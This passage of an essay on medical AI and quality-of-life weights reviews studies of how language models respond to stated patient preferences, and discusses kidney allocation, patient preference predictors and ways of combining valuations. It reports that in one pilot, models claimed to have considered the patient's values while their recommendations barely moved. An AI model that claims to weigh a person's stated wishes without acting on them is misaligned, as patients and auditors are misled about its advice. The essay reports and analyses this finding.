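A hospital might avoid imposing a model's priorities by telling the model what the patient wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with two cases, one of cancer and one of heart disease, drawn from the notes of care workers for Medicaid patients. Basu gave four models each case with no stated preference and then with each of 12 preference statements added. In one statement, the patient says that quality of life matters more to her than length of life and that she wants fewer burdensome side effects. The models recommended a treatment and scored its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

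All four models changed their recommendations, but not by much. The average change was 13% of the largest possible shift for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 and 1.1 points on the scale. When a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in that direction, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time. Yet every response to a stated preference included a claim that the preference had been taken into account.

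The choice of model affected the advice more than what the patient said. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's advice averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point difference is larger than any model's average shift in response to patients' statements. Statements about quality and length of life moved the scores by about 1.1 points on average. A patient who said she cared most about quality of life could therefore get more aggressive advice from one model than a patient with no stated preference got from another.

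Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2, meant to make it more responsive to patients' values. Having the model score each treatment against the patient's values or disclose its own default values helped slightly, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning made it slightly less responsive.

This was a pilot with 104 trials in its main experiment, and the models scored their own recommendations. It also had no standard for how far a recommendation should move. If a patient with chest pain needs an urgent test, a small shift may be correct whatever she prefers. Having a panel of doctors answer the same cases, with and without the statements, would provide that standard. The better-supported finding is that a response can mention the patient's values while the recommendation barely changes, so an auditor should compare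 the recommendations themselves.

### Choosing between patients

Models depart from the public's values when choosing between patients, even though the life-story study might suggest that they simply reproduce those values. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a case from an earlier study of people. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harming his health, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked before falling ill and has since stopped. The model can give the kidney to A or B, or allocate it at random.

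Of the people asked, 67.6% gave the kidney to A and 3.2% gave it to B. Models chose A 9.4% of the time when they reasoned before answering and 24.7% when they did not. Most models nearly always chose random allocation. On average, models rated B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (4.43 out of 5, against 4.42 for people), but they rated it much more unfair to decide on that basis (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people).

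Harris's principle of equal claims seems to require random allocation, as by a coin toss, and some readers will think the models' answer better than the public's. Hosseini and colleagues describe the difference without endorsing either side. For quality weights, this means that agreement between models and the public on imagined lives does not predict agreement on who should be saved, so a health service that wanted its model to follow the public could not assume that it would.

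The study concerns blame for illness, not quality of life. Its two patients differed only in their behaviour, and the researchers made the medical effects of that behaviour equal. They cite an earlier experiment by Dickerson and colleagues in which models rarely chose to flip a coin, and they attribute the difference to these features of their own cases. A model that flips a coin between a smoker and a non-smoker might not do so between someone with paraplegia and someone without it, particularly if the prompt gives each patient's expected QALYs.

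Whether a model may choose at random also affects how to read a better-known result. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to calculate "exchange rates" between lives, such as how many lives in one country counted as much as one in another. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Critics objected that the experiment forced a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed that such findings are sensitive to the question's format, including whether the model can give a neutral answer.

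Forced choices can also reflect habits unrelated to values. In the life-story study, the order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. Researchers can balance the order, as that study did, but a small preference for one position can still decide a choice between options the model treats as equal. The exchange rates are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe old models and the best-known rates compare nationalities, not states of health.

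### A test with EQ-5D states

No published study appears to have asked a language model to value EQ-5D states and compared its answers with both public and first-hand valuations. The closest study is *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, in which GPT-4 predicted choices for 50 synthetic patients built from the answers of people who had had cancer. It tests whether a model can predict a person's choices from their other choices, but not how a model values a health state without such information.

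A direct test would not be hard to run. The public side could follow the survey behind NICE's new value set, which covered 102 health states, according to *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), with about 118 answers for each. The new study could proceed like this:

1. Recruit people in one country who live with a range of conditions, including paraplegia, chronic pain and depression, and have them value their own health by time trade-off.
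2. Have them value some described states too, and have members of the public value the same states and their own health. Comparing all four sets of answers separates the effect of who answers from the effect of the task.
3. Put the same described states to several models before publishing any of the results, so that the models can't repeat them from training text.
4. Ask each model many times, with the options in different orders and with the words of the profile changed.
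5. Repeat the questions with different instructions: no stated viewpoint, the viewpoint of the public, and the viewpoint of someone who has lived in the state for years.

For each state, the researchers could then calculate where the model falls between the two groups:

position = (model's weight − public's weight) ÷ (first-hand weight − public's weight)

A position of 0 means the model's answer matches the public's weight, and 1 means it matches the weight given by people living in the health state. In the paraplegia example, where the public's weight is 0.6 and the other group's is 0.9, a model that answered 0.66 would be at 0.2. The measure is useless where the two groups nearly agree, because a small change in the model's answer would produce a large change in position.

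The study would need to include both states that people rate lower when they live in them and states that they rate higher. Otherwise, a model that gave high weights to every state would look well informed. The table uses invented weights for two models.

| | Public | First-hand | Model A (position) | Model B (position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild state | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 (−1.0) | 0.86 (0.8) |
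| Severe state | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 (0.9) | 0.49 (0.9) |

For the severe state, both models' valuations seem close to those of people who live in it. But Model A also raises its valuation of the mild state, perhaps because it tends not to give up years of life, as seemed true of GPT-5.4. Model B raises its valuation of the severe state and lowers its valuation of the mild one, in line with the people who live in each.

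Matching the average would not be enough, because two groups with the same average can give very different answers. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in psychological testing, warns that simulated respondents can give a narrower range of answers than people do. A model might reproduce the average weight for paraplegia but not the answers of people who find it unbearable or of those who would not give up a day of life to be rid of it.

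Researchers need to check the wording of the profiles separately, because a man with paraplegia can fit two profiles, depending on whether he counts wheeling as walking. They could give models both profiles, then add to each that the man uses a wheelchair and gets about easily. If a model's weight rises sharply only for the profile containing "unable to walk about", its original weight probably reflected that phrase rather than how he lives.

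A model's advice may also differ from the weights it states. VALUEPRISM infers priorities from decisions for that reason, and the same approach would work here. Suppose a model must recommend one of two programmes that extend the same number of lives at the same cost. One gives people with paraplegia ten more years, and the other gives people in full health a number of years that the researchers vary. If the model switches between the programmes at seven years, its advice implies a weight of 0.7 for life with paraplegia, even if it gave 0.9 when asked directly. Researchers should also let the model treat the programmes as equal. If it did so only when both added ten years, it would be valuing the lives equally. If it did so at every number of years, researchers could not infer a weight.

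## Proposals for whose valuation an AI tool should use

A tool might use a weight of 0.7 for life with paraplegia to advise a woman with paraplegia about a risky operation, or to help an insurer decide how much to spend on everyone with her condition. Whose valuation it should use depends largely on which of these it is doing.

When the tool advises a patient with paraplegia about an operation, her own valuation has authority. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes respect for the patient's wishes as the key principle for adults who can decide for themselves. Her valuation has this authority even if she is no better a judge than other people with paraplegia, because she will live with the result and, if nobody else is waiting for the operation, her choice deprives no one of care. Yu and colleagues point out that her utilities may differ from a group's average, so applying the average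 to her raises a problem of autonomy.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, calls for tools that adapt to each patient's values. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She argues that fixed and hidden value judgments in such systems could return medicine to a time when doctors decided what was good for patients.

Even a simple threshold can contain a value judgment. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes tools that recommend follow-up when the probability of cancer passes a threshold, such as 80%. If the follow-up is surgery, the right threshold for a patient is C ÷ (C + M), where C is how bad she thinks an unnecessary operation would be and M is how bad she thinks a missed cancer would be. The right threshold is 80% only if she thinks the unnecessary operation would be four times as bad as the missed cancer, and it falls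 to 20% if she thinks the missed cancer would be four times as bad.

The main objection to relying on a patient's own valuation is that she may misjudge a state she has never been in. A tool can show her what people in that state report and still leave the decision to her.

Dividing resources is different because one patient's rating affects what others get. Suppose two men with the same condition would each gain ten years from the same treatment. One is cheerful by temperament and rates his life at 0.9, and the other rates his at 0.6. A payer that used their own ratings would credit them with 9 and 6 QALYs, so priority would depend on temperament. Patients who knew the rule could also misreport their ratings to get the treatment they needed. A weight pooled from many people avoids both problems.

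### Predicting what a patient would choose

An unconscious patient can't state a valuation, so in many countries a surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide as the patient would have. This standard is called substituted judgment.

Surrogates often mispredict what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. In studies of dementia and other brain disease, median accuracy was 71%, according to *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. *I Wish I Knew* reports that talking about the patient's wishes beforehand may not help much, but at least one of the dementia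 studies found that it did.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule, based on surveys of Americans, predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It predicted patients' wishes as well as the surrogates did. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would also use characteristics such as age, religion and education, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts.

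Researchers have since tested machine-learning versions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether people would want resuscitation, and its models predicted this better than the participants' partners did. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received 28 of a synthetic patient's choices between two cancer treatments and predicted 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient.

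| Who or what predicted | What they predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, 16 studies | Mostly choices about life-saving treatment | 68% |
| Surrogates, easier scenarios | Choices about life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| The 1% rule, same scenarios | Choices about life-saving treatment | 78.5% |
| Machine learning, Swiss survey | Wish for resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, same 28 sample choices for each patient | Choices between cancer treatments | 70.5% |
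| GPT-4, 28 sample choices picked at random | Choices between cancer treatments | 69.9% |

GPT-4's accuracy is close to that of surrogates, but the tasks were too different to show which predicts better. GPT-4 also needed a lot of information. It was right 53% of the time when given five sample choices, barely better than chance, and 64% when given ten. Few unconscious patients will have left even ten recorded choices of that kind.

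Raw accuracy can also make a predictor look better than it is. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' choices about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so assuming that everyone wanted it would have been right more often.

The larger risk for disabled patients is that a predictor learns from people who are only imagining life with a disability. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most seriously ill patients considered needing a breathing tube to live as bad as death or worse. A model that learned from such answers might predict that a long-term ventilator user would refuse rescue. High overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake. If ventilator users made up 1% of the patients in a test, a predictor that was right about 30% of them and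 75% of everyone else would still score 74.6%.

Surrogates have similar worries. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of such predictors, but concerns included bias against minority groups and the use of predictors to deny expensive care. They also wanted surrogates to keep control of how decisions are made.

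In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a more individual version, the P4, which would be a language model further trained on the patient's own data, such as emails and social media posts. Nobody had finished a detailed prototype when they answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They accept that no one can check a prediction with a patient who never wakes up, but point out that this is also true of relatives' predictions. They would test a P4 on people who can still answer for themselves.

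Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model that predicts a patient's preferences is unnecessary when her messages say what she would want, because her family can read them. When the messages don't say, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, expressed in her style, and the family may mistake the result for her view. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and context.

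A defender of the P4 could say that a person's values often emerge from hundreds of small remarks that would mean little alone. But dates matter a great deal for someone whose condition has changed her values. A woman might have written at 20 that she would never live on a machine, then started using a ventilator at 28 and enjoyed her life since. A list of dated quotations would let her family see which view came later.

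### Valuations for decisions about many patients

For coverage and rationing, most proposals use a group's valuation or avoid one. Their advocates and critics have appeared in earlier sections:

| Proposal | Who favours it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled first-hand valuations | Helgesson and colleagues, on grounds of accuracy | They can make cures and improvements look less valuable |
| Informed public valuations | Brazier and colleagues; Loewenstein and Ubel | Whoever selects the information can influence the result |
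| No quality weight in life-saving decisions | Harris; Persad, for triage | A year of agony may count as much as a good year |
| Several valuations, with people choosing | Kahneman | Decisions may become inconsistent |

The last proposal needs a safeguard, because a committee that sees the results before choosing a valuation can pick whichever one supports the decision it already wanted. The committee could avoid this by choosing a valuation for each type of decision in advance and explaining any later exception.

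### Learning preferences from the public's choices

Another approach is to survey people about who should get treatment and fit a model to their answers. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) did this for programmes that match patients with other donors when their own willing donors are incompatible. In a simulation, its algorithm satisfied survey participants' preferences better than earlier algorithms did.

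Studies of this kind typically show people two patients competing for one kidney. They then use the same kind of equation as VALUEPRISM to estimate how much weight people give each feature of the patients, such as years on the waiting list.

This approach avoids one weakness of value sets, because people say how they would share out care instead of how many years of their own lives they would give up. But the paper acknowledges that the kidney-exchange participants were online workers who did not represent society. It suggests perhaps giving more weight to doctors, policy makers and people in the exchange, who would bring first-hand knowledge.

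The choice of features can also introduce judgments about disability. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) both listed how many hours a week each patient could work after a transplant. If the public valued the ability to work, a tool that followed the public's choices would rank many disabled people lower, even if it contained no quality weight.

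Both studies found that people sometimes change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues gave 52 people the same pairs of patients repeatedly over two weeks. In three disputed cases, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice, compared with 1% or less in easy cases. Keswani and colleagues found that 404 people changed their answers at average rates of 6% to 20%. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. People in the smaller study took longer over their unusual answers to the disputed cases, and they changed their answers most when their other choices suggested only a slight preference between the two patients.

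In the same study, models fitted to one person's answers on different days also differed. They agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. But even models fitted to an artificial rule that never changed agreed on only 89%, so more than half of the disagreement between one person's models may come from fitting each model to so few answers.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow a person's earlier preference, her later one or neither when the two differ. If her answer changed because she thought harder about the patients, the later one seems better. If she is torn, always picking the same patient would overstate her certainty, and a tie would represent her better. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a record of choices alone, so they would also have to ask people for their reasons.

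### Means, medians and minorities

After deciding whose answers to use, developers have to combine them, and the method can change how much a group counts.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined a method that averages the importance people give to each feature. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences, and treated each group's list of these figures as an arrow of the same length. The angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. One might expect a minority of 20% to win 20% of the disputes, but their geometry gives it less:

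| Angle between the groups' preferences | Share of all choices on which they disagree | Share of those disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |

The minority loses the most influence when it disagrees most with the majority. If groups exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards them, and their reporting settles into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. Following the preferences of one randomly chosen person for each decision would give the 20% minority a proportional say and remove the reason to exaggerate, but identical patients could then get different answers. Methods based on the median are also harder to manipulate than averaging.

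With quality weights, however, the median can fail to reflect a minority's ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 ventilator users rate their lives at 0.9 and the other 40 rate theirs at 0.2. The mean is 0.62, which matches nobody's rating, while the median is 0.9 and would stay there even if the 40 rated their lives as worse than death. Using the median instead of the mean would raise the value assigned to rescuing any of the 100 and lower the value assigned to relief, even for the 40 who need it most.

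The difference between the mean and median valuations is large in real data. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, reanalysed the answers behind the new UK value set. For profile 53221, which describes someone who can't walk about but has only slight pain and no anxiety, the mean was 0.554 and the median was between 0.70 and 0.80. Ten more years in that state would count for about 5.5 QALYs using the mean and 7 to 8 using the median. Using patients' valuations instead of the public's often changes a weight by less than this gap.

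The method of summarizing responses can also change which of two health states looks worse. Profiles 55333 and 35143 have the same mean, 0.228. Profile 55333 has the higher median, but so many people rated it below 0 that it looks worse to anyone who gives priority to the most pessimistic quarter of respondents. Manski and Mullahy treat this as a choice about inequality that agencies should make openly. An agency that adds up QALYs across patients has a practical reason to prefer means, because the mean, unlike the median, gives the total when multiplied by the number of people.

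### One patient under each proposal

Suppose a woman with a neuromuscular disease uses a ventilator at home. She has pneumonia and will die without intensive care, which would give her about ten more years. She is also eligible for a drug that would improve the use of her arms and hands. Intensive care and later support cost £90,000, and ten years of the drug cost £80,000. The health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY. It first considers each treatment separately, and for the drug it assumes that she will live ten years with or without it. All the figures, including the weights below, are invented.

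| Source of the valuation | Weight now → with the drug | Most it would pay for intensive care | Most it would pay for the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, mean | 0.20 → 0.60 | £60,000 | £120,000 | Drug only |
| Public, median | 0.35 → 0.65 | £105,000 | £90,000 | Both |
| Informed public, mean | 0.40 → 0.70 | £120,000 | £90,000 | Both |
| Ventilator users, mean | 0.75 → 0.85 | £225,000 | £30,000 | Intensive care only |
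| Her own rating | 0.90 → 0.95 | £270,000 | £15,000 | Intensive care only |
| No quality weight for added years | None → none | £300,000 | Depends on another valuation | Intensive care; drug undecided |

Her own rating leads to opposite conclusions about the drug in the two settings. A tool that advises her should recommend it if she is willing to accept its side effects, because she thinks her life would be better with it. A tool that uses her rating to allocate the budget would refuse it because she already rates her life so highly. If she knew how the second tool worked, she could report 0.60 instead of 0.90 and qualify for both treatments.

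If she is unconscious, a predictor could help establish whether she would want intensive care. The 1% rule predicts that she would, because she could still reason, remember and communicate. A more elaborate predictor trained on data from people who dread breathing tubes might predict that she would refuse it. Her own messages about living with the ventilator would be better evidence than either prediction.

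A model of the public's choices would compare her with whoever else needed the bed. If it counted hours of work, she might lose the bed to someone with the same chance of survival. The model could not be used to answer the question about the drug unless researchers had asked people about similar choices. Leaving out quality weights would not protect her from a survival score that wrongly counted the ventilator she always uses as a sign of new lung failure.

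A committee that saw the whole table might use ventilator users' ratings for intensive care and the public's for the drug, and so approve both. But the service would then be willing to pay up to £345,000 for the two treatments together, more than the £300,000 it would pay for ten years in full health. With a fixed budget, other patients could lose care as a result.

Considering the treatments separately can also mislead. With the public's mean, the service refuses intensive care because each added year counts for only 0.20. If the service has already approved the drug, she would live those years at 0.60, and they would count for 6 QALYs. Those are worth £180,000, which is more than the £170,000 cost of both treatments.

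### What a tool would have to disclose

The ventilator user or her family can challenge a recommendation only if they can find out where its valuation came from. Each disclosure below would open a different challenge:

| What the tool would disclose | What she or her family could argue |
|---|---|
| Whether it is predicting her wishes or weighing her claim against others' | A prediction that she would refuse care is really a judgment about cost |
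| Who supplied the valuation, and how many of them used a ventilator | Hardly any had lived as she does |
| The state they rated and the question they answered | They rated a breathing tube in hospital, not a ventilator at home |
| How developers combined the answers | The median would have approved intensive care |
| What it would recommend under another valuation | The refusal depends on whom the developers asked |
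| For a predictor, its accuracy for people with her disability | It is often wrong about ventilator users |
| For a language model, its version, its instructions and its advice when no preference is stated | It started from a view that she does not share |
| Who chose the valuation and who can change it | This is the body that should reconsider it |

Basu describes a proposal from a symposium on AI in health care for "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. The labels would separate allocative values, which concern resources and business models, from values about individual care, such as tolerance of risk and the importance of quality of life. Separating them would help address surrogates' fear that a prediction about a patient's wishes might be a way to save money.

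One label per model would not be enough, because a model's default advice can vary from case to case. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2's default advice scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. The symposium also concluded that no existing organisation had the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to run a labelling scheme.

Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but most items in the table do not require them to publish code. The most useful disclosure for a patient is probably what the tool would have recommended under another valuation, since she could use it without understanding how the weight was calculated. For intensive care, hospitals would have to publish this information in advance, because a family may have only hours to object.
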